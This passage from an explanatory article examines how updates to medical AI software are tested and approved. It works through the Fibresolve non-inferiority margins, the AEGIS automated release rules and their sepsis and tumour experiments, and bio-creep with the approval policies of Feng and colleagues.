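Ten percent of 83 is about eight patients. Version 1 found 34 of the 83, so a new version that found 26 would be close to the limit of "no worse" under this margin, although it would miss almost a quarter of the patients whom version 1 finds. For specificity, the margin allows about 22 false alarms among the 217 patients without IPF, on top of the 29 that version 1 raised.

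An update that found eight fewer patients than version 1 would have failed this test, because the test allows for chance. By the formula above, an update that found no new patients could miss at most four that version 1 found and still pass. The sensitivity floor is stricter still, because an update must find at least 33 of the 83 patients, only one fewer than version 1 found, to be significantly above 30% at the 5% level.

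This protection comes from the small size of the test set. With ten times as many patients, a version with a sensitivity of about 33% would pass the floor, and one whose true loss was 8 points could usually pass the margin too. More data make the test a more accurate check of whether a version meets its designers' limits, so those limits have to be acceptable in themselves.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues explain that the protocol "anchored" the margin to the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1. Version 1 had a sensitivity of 41.0%, and the interval started at 31.0%, which gives a margin of 10 points. The margin therefore depends on how precisely the first study measured version 1. If that study had included fewer patients with IPF, the interval would have been wider and the same reasoning would have justified a looser margin. For specificity, the interval starts only 5 points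 below the estimate, but the protocol still allows a margin of 10 points.

The European Medicines Agency's 2005 guideline, which the agency's new draft is to replace, required drug companies to justify a margin on both clinical and statistical grounds. A clinical justification for Fibresolve would have to start with the effect on patients, stating how many more late diagnoses or needless biopsies would be acceptable and in return for what benefit.

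A new model with a slightly lower score could still be worth adopting if, for example, it is cheaper or easier to interpret than the old one (*Beyond Point Estimates*, 2026). Version 2 needs more information about each patient than version 1 does, so its main attraction is better accuracy. Doctors would probably have little reason to want it if it found eight fewer patients.

### What a smaller margin costs

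A maker that wants a smaller margin needs more patients. If the two versions are truly equally good, the approximate number of patients with the disease is:

*n* = (*z*α + *z*β)² × ψ / Δ²

In this formula, ψ is the share of these patients on whom the versions disagree. The two *z* values depend on the acceptable risk of error: *z*α is 1.96 for a 2.5% risk of passing a version that is worse by the full margin, and *z*β is 1.28 for a 90% chance (the test's "power") of passing a version that is just as good as the old one.

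Suppose the versions disagree on 5% of patients with the disease, close to the 6% seen with Fibresolve. The last column of the table uses the more cautious standard error in Shan and colleagues' formula:

| Margin | Patients with the disease, simple formula | Patients with the disease, cautious formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 53 | 91 |
| 5 points | 211 | 277 |
| 2 points | 1,314 | 1,412 |

The simple formula divides by the square of the margin, so cutting the margin to a fifth multiplies the number of patients needed by 25. The 83 patients with IPF are about enough for a margin of 10 points and far too few for 5. But IMVARIA could have halved the specificity margin to 5 points without recruiting more patients, because the two versions disagreed on only five of the 217 patients without IPF.

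A 2-point margin for sensitivity would require about 1,300 patients with IPF. Only 28% of the PUFAIR cohort had the disease, so a similar cohort would need roughly 4,700 people. Ahmad and colleagues cite estimates that between 3 and 45 people in 100,000 have IPF, and in their cohort the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days. The wrist-fracture program is in a better position. If a fifth of its 2,000 test X-rays show fractures, the maker has 400 cases, enough for a margin of about 4 points at the same rate of disagreement.

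These numbers would be much larger if the two versions disagreed more often. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* includes a formula for how often two tests should disagree if their errors are unrelated. For sensitivities of 41.0% and 44.6%, they would disagree on 49% of the patients with the disease, which would require about ten times as many patients as a disagreement rate of 5%. Testing an update takes relatively few patients because most of the new version's answers are the same as the old one's. A complete redesign could need many more, even if its overall accuracy were identical to the old version's.

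### The case for reusing the old test, and its limits

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, who include IMVARIA's chief executive, Joshua Reicher, argue that comparing versions on a fixed set of known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for each revision. They say that bringing such an improvement into an authorised product could previously take years. The costly part of the evidence, the diagnoses of 300 people, already existed, and they published their results less than nine months after FDA cleared the plan. Their argument is a good one when the change is modest and the model still does the same job.

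The paper's claim that changes advance "only when performance is maintained or improved" is stronger than its criteria support. Version 2 scored higher than version 1, but the margin would also allow a somewhat worse version to pass.

The researchers acknowledge that the study is not an independent validation because it reused the PUFAIR patients. Repeated use of the same test cases also raises a separate statistical problem. The researchers note that many of the subgroups were small, that some patients lacked the extra measurements, and that the software remained weak in people with near-normal lung capacity, where both versions found only 11.8% of the IPF cases.

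Some of these limits also affect the main comparison. The European Medicines Agency warns that a study with little ability to detect differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are, and so makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. In the Fibresolve study, 29 patients had no lung capacity measurement, so version 2 used version 1's model for them and gave the same answer. Eight of these patients had IPF, which left 75 IPF patients whom the new model assessed. If version 2 detected eight fewer IPF patients than version 1, sensitivity would fall by about 11 points among those 75, compared with 10 points among all the IPF patients.

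The choice of scans matters more. Fibresolve's label restricts it to scans with slices no more than 3 millimetres thick, but only 137 of the 300 patients had such scans. Among these patients, version 2 found 23 of the 40 with IPF, against 22 for version 1, and correctly ruled it out in 82 of the 97 without it, against 80. Version 2 passed the 80% specificity floor on all 300 patients but would have failed it on these 137 alone. Its specificity for them was 84.5%, with an interval from 76.0% to 90.4%, so the true figure could be below the floor. A one-sided test against the floor gives a p-value of about 0.16, again calculated from the published counts.

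Version 1 had the same weakness. FDA pointed out in 2024 that its specificity on thin-slice scans might be as low as 73%, and relied on specialists to review the software's answers before anyone acted on them. The plan's test did not require IMVARIA to fix the weakness in the update.

### Which steps could software have run?

Once the test set and criteria were in place, a script like the one for the wrist-fracture program could have run the rest of the test, checked the results against the floors and the margin, and issued the pass. The researchers did their calculations in Python with widely used statistical packages, and another team with the same data could repeat them.

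The diagnoses needed surgeons, pathologists and lung specialists. People also had to decide that 10 points was an acceptable loss, that the floors should apply to all 300 patients rather than the 137 with thin-slice scans, and that the new model was a change the plan allowed. A script would apply these choices even if they were bad.

IMVARIA also had to review and approve the new version itself, as FDA reminded the company in its clearance letter for the plan. The overall result was a clear pass, but a reviewer who also looked at the results for thin-slice scans would have had to decide whether a specificity that might be below 80% was good enough, given that the version already in use had the same problem.

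## How can software make the release decision by itself?

IMVARIA judged one update, which passed comfortably. Software that decides about every update also needs rules for harder cases, such as a new version that is acceptable but slightly worse than the current one, new data that look unusual, or a released version that has begun to fail. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Swedish medical university Karolinska Institutet, sets out such rules and applies them to two medical tasks.

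AEGIS (AI/ML Evaluation and Governance Infrastructure for Safety) is experimental. Afdideh and colleagues tested it on stored public data, using models not meant for patients. They released the code with a preprint in March 2026, and the journal version followed in October.

### From new data to a decision

AEGIS works in rounds:

1. A batch of new cases arrives. People label the cases by criteria set in advance, and experts settle disagreements in a sample of them. Uncertain cases stay out until someone resolves them.
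2. The software runs the released version on the batch and checks whether the patients' measurements differ from earlier ones.
3. The batch joins the training data, and the software retrains the model to produce a candidate version.
4. The software runs the candidate on a fixed test set, which the team calls the "golden dataset".
5. A set of rules turns the results into a decision about the candidate and, separately, an alarm or no alarm about the released version.
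6. The software records the scores, the thresholds, the reasons for the decision and a digital fingerprint of each dataset, so that an auditor can reconstruct what happened.

AEGIS therefore automates the test and the decision. The experiments did not include the next step, installing the new version. People still supply the correct answers in step 1 and review the candidate after some of the possible decisions in step 5.

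### Four rules and an alarm

The software goes through four rules in order and stops at the first that applies. In the sepsis experiment, they were:

| Rule | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Safety floor | Sensitivity below 65% | Reject |
| Regression from a reference | Sensitivity more than 1.5 points below that of the first approved version, or below 66%, or specificity below 60% | Clinical review |
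| Data drift | Between 30% and 70% of the monitored measurements have shifted, or there is a concern about fairness or explainability | Conditional approval |
| Everything else | None of the above | Approve |

Clinical review means people must examine the candidate before anyone uses it. Conditional approval allows use with closer monitoring. The order prevents a version below the safety floor from getting conditional approval just because the data have also drifted.

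The alarm runs in parallel and concerns only the released version. It goes off if that version's sensitivity on the new batch is below 65%, if that sensitivity is at least 2 to 3 points lower than on the test set, or if more than 90% of the measurements have shifted. An alarm can accompany any of the four decisions but is most serious alongside a rejection, because the version in use may be failing and there is nothing to replace it with.

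The team based the 65% floor on the pooled sensitivity of standard early warning scores for sepsis, so that the software would not perform worse than existing practice. The team calls all its thresholds illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to derive its own from a formal risk analysis.

Two features of these rules would need attention before anyone used them. The sepsis rules compare a candidate only with the first approved version, although FDA recommends a comparison with the most recent one too. Under the drift rule, a candidate gets conditional approval if half the measurements have shifted, but full approval with no alarm if 80% have shifted. Afdideh and colleagues deliberately left a gap between 70% and 90% to stop the system from switching back and forth between conditional approval and alarm. Extending conditional approval up to 90% would have closed the gap.

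### The sepsis experiment

The experiment used records of 20,336 intensive care patients at Hospital A, taken from a public research competition. The team set aside 4,067 of these patients as the test set. The paper does not include the number of test patients who had sepsis, but the published sensitivities fit a total of 376, which the patient counts below assume.

The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. It used measurements from each patient's whole stay, including the length of the stay, so it could not have provided a warning in time. The team chose it only to test the rules.

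| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Drift score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (first version) | 72.3% | 93.3% | 0 | Approve |
| 1–5 | About 1,626 patients from Hospital A per round | 74.2–75.3% | 92.6–93.2% | 0 | Approve |
| 6 | Half Hospital A, half Hospital B | 80.9% | 88.1% | 0.412 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | 3,000 patients from Hospital A | 70.2% | 95.0% | 0 | Clinical review |
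| 8 | 100 patients with distorted measurements | 69.7% | 95.6% | 1.000 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | 3,000 patients from Hospital A | 82.4% | 85.6% | 0.029 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 records with distorted measurements and wrong labels | 42.8% | 99.9% | 1.000 | Reject, with alarm |

The drift score is the share of 34 monitored measurements that have shifted.

Only the first six versions came from ordinary retraining. Afdideh and colleagues designed rounds 6 to 10 to produce particular decisions. In round 6 they mixed in real patients from a second hospital. In round 8 they multiplied the measurements by five, then shifted them by five standard deviations. In round 10 they reversed the labels of 80% of the patients with sepsis and 30% of the others, and added random noise. Getting the intended decisions shows that the code follows its design but, as they acknowledge, not that the system would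 catch problems nobody had planned.

Round 10 shows why the choice of measure matters. A check based on ROC-AUC alone would have passed that version of the model, although it missed more than half of the sepsis cases. The team calculated ROC-AUC as well, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. It was 0.912 in round 10, slightly below the first version's 0.922 and far above the team's floor of 0.70. The model still ranked patients well, but it missed so many cases because its threshold for raising an alarm had moved too far.

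Rejecting this version would not have kept the corrupted records out of the training data, because in the experiment each batch is added whatever the decision. After round 10, the corrupted records made up 51% of the training data, and the next candidate would have learned from them too. The general design of AEGIS includes expert review before a batch is added, and a real system would need to enforce that review.

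### Why round 8 passed and round 7 did not

The candidate in round 7 found 264 of the 376 patients with sepsis, and AEGIS sent it to clinical review. The candidate in round 8 found 262, and AEGIS approved it.

Under the rules as printed, both should have gone to review. The first approved version had a sensitivity of 72.3%, so with a tolerance of 1.5 points, any candidate below 70.8% needs a human decision. Round 8 was 2.6 points below the reference. The paper also gives a stricter example approval formula with four conditions. Measured by sensitivity, round 8 fails three: it is too far below the reference, it is worse than the previous round, and the data have drifted too much.

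The explanation is in the paper's ablation, an analysis that shows what each part of a system contributes by leaving parts out. The team applied the rules to the same rounds again, starting with the safety floor and adding one component at a time:

| Rules in force | Round 6 | Round 7 | Round 8 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety floor only | Approve | Approve | Approve | Reject |
| Plus regression from the reference | Approve | Review | Review | Reject |
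| Plus data drift | Conditional | Review | Review | Reject |
| Plus alarm (full system) | Conditional | Review | Approve, alarm | Reject, alarm |

Adding the alarm changed round 8 from review to approval. Afdideh and colleagues attribute this to a "gold-standard deferral" that comes with the alarm. They do not define the term, but the comparison with the first version cannot have been active, because round 8 stayed approved even when they cut the tolerance from 1.5 points to zero. Raising the separate 66% limit to 71% did change the decision. In effect, an alarm lowers the sensitivity a candidate needs for approval from 70.8% to 66%.

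The team argues that trouble with the released version "accelerates the case for deploying the new model". This makes sense if the new model handles the troublesome data better, but nothing in round 8 shows that it did. Only 100 of its 20,994 training records had distorted measurements, and the test set had none. On the test set, the last fully approved version, from round 5, had found 283 patients with sepsis, 21 more than the proposed replacement. An alarm is a reason for closer human review, but here it removed that review. It would be safer to run both versions on the batch that set off the alarm and send the results to a reviewer.

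In the ablation, every component changed at least one decision, but this is a weak test of their value because the team had designed the rounds to trigger them.

The team also estimated how stable each decision was by repeating it on 1,000 random resamples of the patients. The decision stayed the same in at least 93% of resamples for round 8, but in only 59% for round 7. These figures measure how consistently the rules give the same answer on slightly different patients, not whether the rules are right. Round 8's decision was stable mainly because the comparison that round 8 would have failed was switched off.

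### More false alarms, still approved

In round 9, sensitivity rose to 82.4% but specificity fell to 85.6%, from 93.3% for the first version. AEGIS approved the candidate without conditions.

On the test set, the first version found 272 patients with sepsis and raised about 250 false alarms. The round 9 version found 310 and raised about 530, so the share of warnings that were correct fell from 52% to 37%. The change would have been even more abrupt for staff who had been using the round 8 version, which raised only about 160 false alarms, because a single update would have more than tripled that number.

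Accepting more false alarms to detect more sepsis might be worthwhile, since untreated sepsis can kill. But staff who receive too many false alarms may start to ignore them. AEGIS made this trade-off without human review. Its rules compare sensitivity with that of the first version but check specificity only against fixed limits, and a specificity below 60% triggers review. At 60%, the program would raise almost 1,500 false alarms on the same patients, six times as many as at the start.

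The Fibresolve protocol applied its margin to both measures, and AEGIS could do the same. With a tolerance of 1.5 points on specificity, AEGIS would have sent rounds 6 and 9 to clinical review and still approved the first five updates.

Most of these swings probably came from the threshold, which the software reset each time it retrained the model, aiming for 75% sensitivity on the training data. ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, stayed between 0.912 and 0.924. A maker could treat a new threshold as a separate change with its own limits, so that an update meant to improve the model does not also alter how often it interrupts staff.

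### Detecting data from a second hospital

The team also tested the drift score on real differences between hospitals, without distorting any data. The score uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of a measurement in two groups of patients, so it can detect changes in spread as well as average. With 34 measurements, a few would look different by chance, so the software applies a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each one. At least 11 of the 34 must differ significantly for the score to reach the lower threshold of 0.30.

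For each batch size, the team drew 100 batches from Hospital A and 100 from Hospital B and compared them with a reference group from Hospital A:

| Patients per batch | Average score, Hospital A | Average score, Hospital B | Hospital B batches above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.083 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.153 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0.266 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.396 | 100% |
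| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.538 | 100% |

No Hospital A batch crossed the threshold at any size. With 100 independent batches, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Afdideh and colleagues also caution that the rate may not be zero.

At 100 patients the score separated the two hospitals perfectly, but the rule never triggered because the threshold was too high for a batch of that size. The score rises with sample size because a significance test can detect smaller differences in larger groups. The same difference between hospitals scored 0.153 with 100 patients and 0.538 with 1,000. The team concludes that a maker should wait for about 500 patients, combine evidence from several batches, or use a lower threshold for small batches. A threshold tied to batch size would be quicker than waiting, which could take a small hospital a long time.

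None of the Hospital B batches reached 0.90, the level that sets off the alarm. The team considers this appropriate because they reserve the alarm for extreme changes. However, drift alone would not set off the alarm after a move to a different hospital. The alarm would depend on the released version's sensitivity, which the software can calculate only after someone has established which patients had sepsis.

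The detector also checks each measurement separately, so it can miss a change in how two measurements relate to each other. And because it checks only the measurements, it can miss a change in their relationship to the disease if the measurements themselves stay the same.

### The brain-tumour experiment

For the second experiment, the team used software that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. The Dice score measures how well the software's outline matches an expert's. It is twice the area or volume that the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their sizes, and ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

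The test set consisted of 200 patients scanned after treatment. A model trained on the other 1,150 scored 0.726. The team used this score as the reference and set the safety floor 0.05 lower, at 0.676. The team then started again with 200 training patients and added more in each round. It switched off conditional approval and clinical review, reasoning that a version is either good enough for planning surgery and radiotherapy or not. A candidate had to reach the floor and score higher than the last approved version, with no tolerance. An alarm went off if the score on the new batch was lower than on the previous one.

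| Round | Training patients | Score on test set | Score on new batch | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.646 | 0.694 | Reject |
| 2 | 400 | 0.673 | 0.748 | Reject |
| 3 | 600 | 0.690 | 0.745 | Approve, alarm |
| 4 | 800 | 0.700 | 0.758 | Approve |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.725 | 0.735 | Approve, alarm |
| 6 | 1,150 | 0.726 | 0.836 | Approve |
| 7 | 1,350 | 0.742 | 0.892 | Approve |
| 8 | 1,550 | 0.723 | 0.910 | Reject |
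| 9 | 1,750 | 0.714 | 0.900 | Reject, alarm |
| 10 | 1,950 | 0.706 | 0.904 | Reject |
| 11 | 2,150 | 0.707 | 0.931 | Reject |
| 12 | 2,401 | 0.698 | – | Reject |

AEGIS approved five versions and rejected seven. The later rejections began after the team started adding scans from before surgery, which look different because they lack the cavity that surgery leaves. The test set contained no such scans. The round 11 version scored 0.931 on a new batch of them, the highest figure in the table, but AEGIS rejected it for its score on patients after treatment. This is the right decision for a device meant only for those patients, but a device meant for both groups would need a test set that includes both.

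### Real change or noise?

AEGIS compared single scores without confidence intervals in both experiments. In round 6 of the tumour experiment, it approved a version because it scored 0.726 instead of 0.725. The standard deviation between patients was about 0.31, so the standard error of an average over 200 patients is about 0.022, and a gain of 0.001 is no evidence of improvement.

The rejections are harder to judge. Round 8 scored 0.019 below round 7. Since both versions processed the same patients, the uncertainty in this difference depends on how strongly their scores correlate across patients, which the paper does not report. If the correlation were 0.9, the 95% interval for the drop would run from about zero to 0.038, so the drop might not be real. With the same correlation, the interval for the drop from round 7 to round 12 would run from 0.024 to 0.064, so that drop is hard to attribute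 to chance in the choice of test patients.

Afdideh and colleagues argue that the rejections reflect real deterioration, because rounds 8 to 12 would still have failed with a tolerance of up to 0.018. That shows how far the scores fell but not how much they vary by chance. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the tolerance. At 0.019 all five versions pass, because each approval lowers the score that the next candidate has to match.

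If every version must beat the last approved one, a version that scores well by luck sets a standard that equally good successors will usually fail to meet. If six versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the sixth would have a one-in-six probability of scoring highest.

The alarms in this experiment are weaker still. In round 3, the score on the new batch was 0.003 lower than on the previous one, but the two batches contained different patients, and the standard error of the difference was about 0.03. The drops behind the other two alarms were also smaller than their standard errors. Judging by the training numbers, the first scans from before surgery arrived in round 6. This was the largest real change in the data, but it triggered no alarm because the score rose.

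Sepsis has a similar problem, even though its test set is larger. Only about 376 of the 4,067 patients had sepsis, so the 95% confidence interval around a sensitivity of 70% is roughly 4.6 percentage points either way, three times the tolerance. In round 7, three more correct answers would have changed the decision from clinical review to approval. The team nevertheless considers single scores adequate for this test set because of its total size, and recommends confidence intervals for samples below about 500.

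AEGIS can instead use a non-inferiority test like the one for Fibresolve, which the team recommends for real products with smaller samples. A margin of 1.5 points would require about 2,300 patients with sepsis, by the simple formula for sample size, if the two versions disagreed on 5% of them. A maker with fewer such patients would have to accept a wider margin or send more updates to human reviewers.

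The same argument applies to alarms about the released version. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, call for monitoring based on statistically valid tests that need few labelled cases. They describe current monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive, and cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release. AEGIS is more systematic, but an alarm triggered by any drop, however small, would soon stop being useful.

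### How much work is left for people

AEGIS depends on correct labels, and the paper lists labelling errors and disagreements among its limitations. It does not measure the computing, storage or human work the system would require. Labelling could easily take more time than the final decision, so automating the decision may save less than it seems. The paper also warns that someone could tamper with new data in a way that harms a particular group of patients but leaves the overall scores intact. It suggests running older versions in the background and looking for sudden disagreements with the current one as a possible defence.

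The legal consequences of each decision are not automatic either. Afdideh and colleagues match approval to changes within a PCCP and suggest that a candidate needing clinical review may fall outside it, but they call these analogies and advise makers to consult a lawyer. They also match rejection to a new 510(k), though a maker would need one only if it still wanted to release the rejected version.

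Other systems leave more of the decision to people. The AEGIS paper contrasts its approach with a framework at Duke Health, which has a committee review clinical algorithms at set milestones and specifies no automated metrics. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) covers an AI agent that works inside electronic health records. Its framework combines scoring against a rubric, feedback from the clinicians who use the agent, technical monitoring and cost tracking, and uses the results to guide further changes. Clinicians' feedback can reveal problems that no threshold covers, such as a correct warning that arrives too late to help, but this feedback comes only after the software is in use.

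## Can a device get worse although every update passed its test?

IMVARIA published the test of one update, and AEGIS evaluated about a dozen candidate versions in each experiment. A device that updates every month for ten years would go through 120 tests. Over that many updates, each version might be slightly worse than the last and still pass. A test that rarely passes a bad update will also eventually pass one if the maker runs it often enough.

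### Bio-creep in drug trials

Statisticians call the gradual decline *bio-creep*. The main study of it in medical software is *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019), which traces the term to drug research and credits *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2008).

*A victim of its own progress*, a review of migraine trials, explains how treatments can get worse although each one passed its trial. One trial shows that drug B is not worse than drug A by more than a set margin. A later trial shows the same for drug C against drug B. Doctors then assume that C keeps most of the benefit that A showed over a placebo, although nobody has compared C with A or with a placebo. The review recommends basing the margin partly on the original placebo trials.

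A well-run trial should rarely pass a drug that is worse by the full margin, but poorly run trials pass more of them. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* describes four successive treatments, the first 10% less effective than standard care and the last 40% less effective. If only a tenth of the participants switch to the other treatment during a trial, the chance of wrongly accepting the new one can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, because switching makes the two groups more alike. Similarly, the 29 Fibresolve patients for whom version 2 fell back on version 1's model made the two versions' results more alike.

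The problem can also affect physical devices. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns that it can occur when makers test new coronary stents or heart valves only against the previous generation.

It is less clear how often bio-creep happens in practice. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson) simulated series of drug trials and found it rare, unless the effect of the comparison drug changed from one trial to the next. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) collected the results of registered trials and found that the average effect favoured the new treatments. But drug companies need years to replace a drug, while Feng and colleagues point out that software is quick and easy to change and that its developers can adjust each proposal based on how earlier ones did.

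### How permitted losses add up

Suppose the wrist-fracture program starts with a sensitivity of 92%. Its protocol has no fixed floor and requires only that each candidate be no more than 4 points worse than the released version. Every new version is in fact 2 points worse than the last:

| Version | True sensitivity | Missed fractures per 400 | Change from previous version | Change from original |
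|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 32 | – | – |
| 1 | 90% | 40 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 88% | 48 | −2 | −4 |
| 3 | 86% | 56 | −2 | −6 |
| 4 | 84% | 64 | −2 | −8 |
| 5 | 82% | 72 | −2 | −10 |

After five updates, the program misses more than twice as many fractures as the original version did. Every test result was correct, because each version was within 4 points of the one before it.

If each of these candidates were tested on 400 fractures and disagreed with the released version on 5% of them, it would have about a 56% chance of passing, by the formula used for Fibresolve. A maker that trained another candidate after each failure and tested it on new cases would need fewer than two attempts per step on average.

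Comparing each update with the original would soon stop the decline. Version 2 is worse than the original by exactly the margin, so it would have a 5% chance of passing, and version 3 would have almost none. A fixed floor can also stop the decline if it is close enough to the device's starting performance. Fibresolve's sensitivity floor of 30% is 11 points below the result for version 1.

### Twenty tries at a 5% risk

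Now suppose that the maker proposes 20 worthless updates, each bad enough that it should fail but with a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the maker tests each one on new patients, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The chance is 40% with ten such updates and 92% with 50. This problem exists even if every candidate must meet the same fixed standard. It is worse if each version only has to match the previous one, because an update that passes by luck then becomes the standard for the next.

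The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which AEGIS uses for its drift score. With 20 updates, the maker would divide the 5% by 20 and allow each test a 0.25% risk of a false pass. The chance of any false pass across the 20 tests would then be at most 5%. By the simple sample-size formula, each test would need about twice as many patients to keep a 90% chance of passing an update that is as good as the released version.

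A maker also has to know the number of updates in advance to divide the risk equally. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) avoids this by giving each update a smaller share than the last. The share for update number *k* is proportional to 1/*k*², which keeps the total risk within a fixed limit however many updates there are. With a limit of 5%, the first update would get a 3% risk and the tenth 0.03%, so later updates need much stronger evidence.

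### Which updates are acceptable

Feng and colleagues imagine a manufacturer that proposes one candidate version at each time point, such as every month. An automatic policy tests each candidate and determines whether it becomes the recommended version. The policy uses only cases collected after the proposal, because the candidate may have been trained on earlier ones.

Feng and colleagues let the maker propose any update, including one that makes the device worse. A maker might do so with good intentions, such as making the software cheaper or simpler by using fewer measurements. It might also misjudge a model that has learned quirks of its training data. Or it might have commercial motives. Feng and colleagues note that drug companies have made changes of little medical value to extend patents or to sell a supposedly improved product.

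A candidate is *acceptable* as a replacement for an earlier version if it meets two conditions:

- It is not worse than the earlier version by more than a margin, ε, on any measure.
- It is better than the earlier version on at least one measure.

The second condition makes this stricter than the Fibresolve test, which a slightly worse version could pass. It still doesn't prevent bio-creep. Take a margin of 5 points and a device with a sensitivity and specificity of 79%. The first update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25. The second does the reverse:

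| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.00% | 79.00% |
| After first update | 76.50% | 80.25% |
| After second update | 77.75% | 77.75% |

Each update is an acceptable replacement for the version before it because it improves one measure and stays within the margin on the other. But after these updates, the device is worse than the original on both measures.

### Six policies

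Feng and colleagues compared six ways of deciding:

| Policy | When it approves a candidate |
|---|---|
| Fixed | Never, so the original stays in use |
| Blind | Always |
| Baseline | When a test at the 5% level shows it is acceptable compared with the original |
| Reset | When a test at the 5% level shows it is acceptable compared with the last approved version |
| BAC | When tests show it is acceptable compared with every approved version, within a limited total risk |
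| BABR | As for BAC, but proven improvements increase the permitted risk |

The Blind, Baseline and Reset policies do not guarantee any limit on errors. Fixed never approves an update, so it cannot approve a bad one. BAC (bad approval count) and BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) can approve updates while guaranteeing a limit on errors.

Real protocols resemble the simpler policies. The Fibresolve plan compares each new version with the prior one, as Reset does, but adds fixed performance minimums. The AEGIS sepsis rules compare each candidate with the first approved version, as Baseline does, but without a significance test.

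FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original version and the most recent one. These comparisons prevent a device from falling far below its starting point but may not protect later improvements. If the fracture program improved from 92% to 97%, a 4-point margin would let it fall in steps to 95%, 93%, 91% and 89%. Every version would be within 4 points of both the original and its predecessor. Comparing each candidate with all approved versions would stop the decline at 93%.

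### How the guaranteed policy works

Feng and colleagues call an approval *bad* if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it, including the original. The policy limits the expected number of bad approvals within a window of recent time points. For a window of width *W* ending at time *T*, this is the sum of the probabilities of a bad approval at each point:

BAC(*T*) = Σ P(bad approval at time *t*), for *t* from *T* − *W* to *T*

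In the simulations, the window was 15 time points and the limit was 0.2, so the chance of any bad approval within a window was at most 20%.

If the maker proposes one candidate a month, the policy works like this:

1. When a candidate arrives, the policy sets aside part of the 0.2 as the risk it will take on that candidate.
2. As new cases come in, it tests whether the candidate is acceptable compared with the original. If the candidate passes, the policy compares it with the next approved version, and so on up to the latest. It stops at the first failure.
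3. A candidate that fails can try again as more cases accumulate, up to a time limit, which was five time points in most of the simulations. The risk from step 1 covers all these attempts.
4. If the policy approves another version in the meantime, the waiting candidate has to pass a comparison with that one too.
5. A candidate that passes every comparison becomes the recommended version.
6. Once the test is old enough to drop out of the window, the risk set aside for it becomes available for new candidates.

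The order of the comparisons in step 2 lets one share of risk cover all of them. Suppose the policy has already approved versions 0, 3 and 7, and candidate 9 is acceptable compared with version 0 but not with version 3. Candidate 9 could be wrongly approved only if it passed the comparison with version 3 by mistake. The policy has limited the chance of that mistake, and the comparison with version 7 can only make approval harder. The extra comparisons need no extra diagnoses, because the maker can run all the old versions on the same new cases, but it does have to keep those versions working.

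The recovery in step 6 keeps the policy running. Without a window, the policy would use up its allowance, recover none of it, and eventually approve almost nothing. With the window, a test that starts in month 1 and takes its full five months ends in month 6 and drops out after month 21. However, the guarantee then applies to each 15-month window, not to the life of the device. Ten years of monthly proposals contain eight such windows, so the limit would permit an expected 1.6 bad approvals in total.

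BABR is meant for devices that improve quickly. It names an approved version a new *benchmark* if tests show that it is at least as good as the previous benchmark on every measure and better on at least one. The policy then limits the expected number of bad approvals divided by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks. With a limit of 0.2 and two new benchmarks expected in the window, the expected number of bad approvals could reach 0.6 instead of 0.2. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks rather than approvals because a maker could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two versions, each acceptable as a replacement for the other. Switching would not add benchmarks, since each one must improve on the last.

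### What happened in the simulations

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with artificial data and a margin of 5 points on sensitivity and specificity. This table shows the average sensitivity of the final version in four scenarios:

| Policy | Slowly worsening proposals | Proposals that rise and fall | Growing training data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
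| Blind | – | 71.1% | 95.8% | 80.3% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% | 80.3% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% | 80.2% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% | 80.1% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 95.4% | 80.2% |

The researchers left Blind out of the first scenario because it always ended with a useless model.

In that scenario, the maker alternately sacrificed sensitivity and specificity over 200 time points, as in the 79% example. Reset approved about nine updates per run. Sensitivity fell from about 79% to 71.5%, and specificity fell to 71.9%. The two guaranteed policies approved about one update per run and ended near 78% on both measures. Baseline did equally well because it compared each proposal with the original, which was already the best version.

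Baseline failed in the second scenario, where the proposals improved for 15 time points and then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten. Once the device was well above its starting level, almost any proposal could beat the original. Baseline approved about 42 updates per run, and the expected number of bad approvals within a window peaked at 6.3. Reset, by contrast, was slightly ahead of the guaranteed policies.

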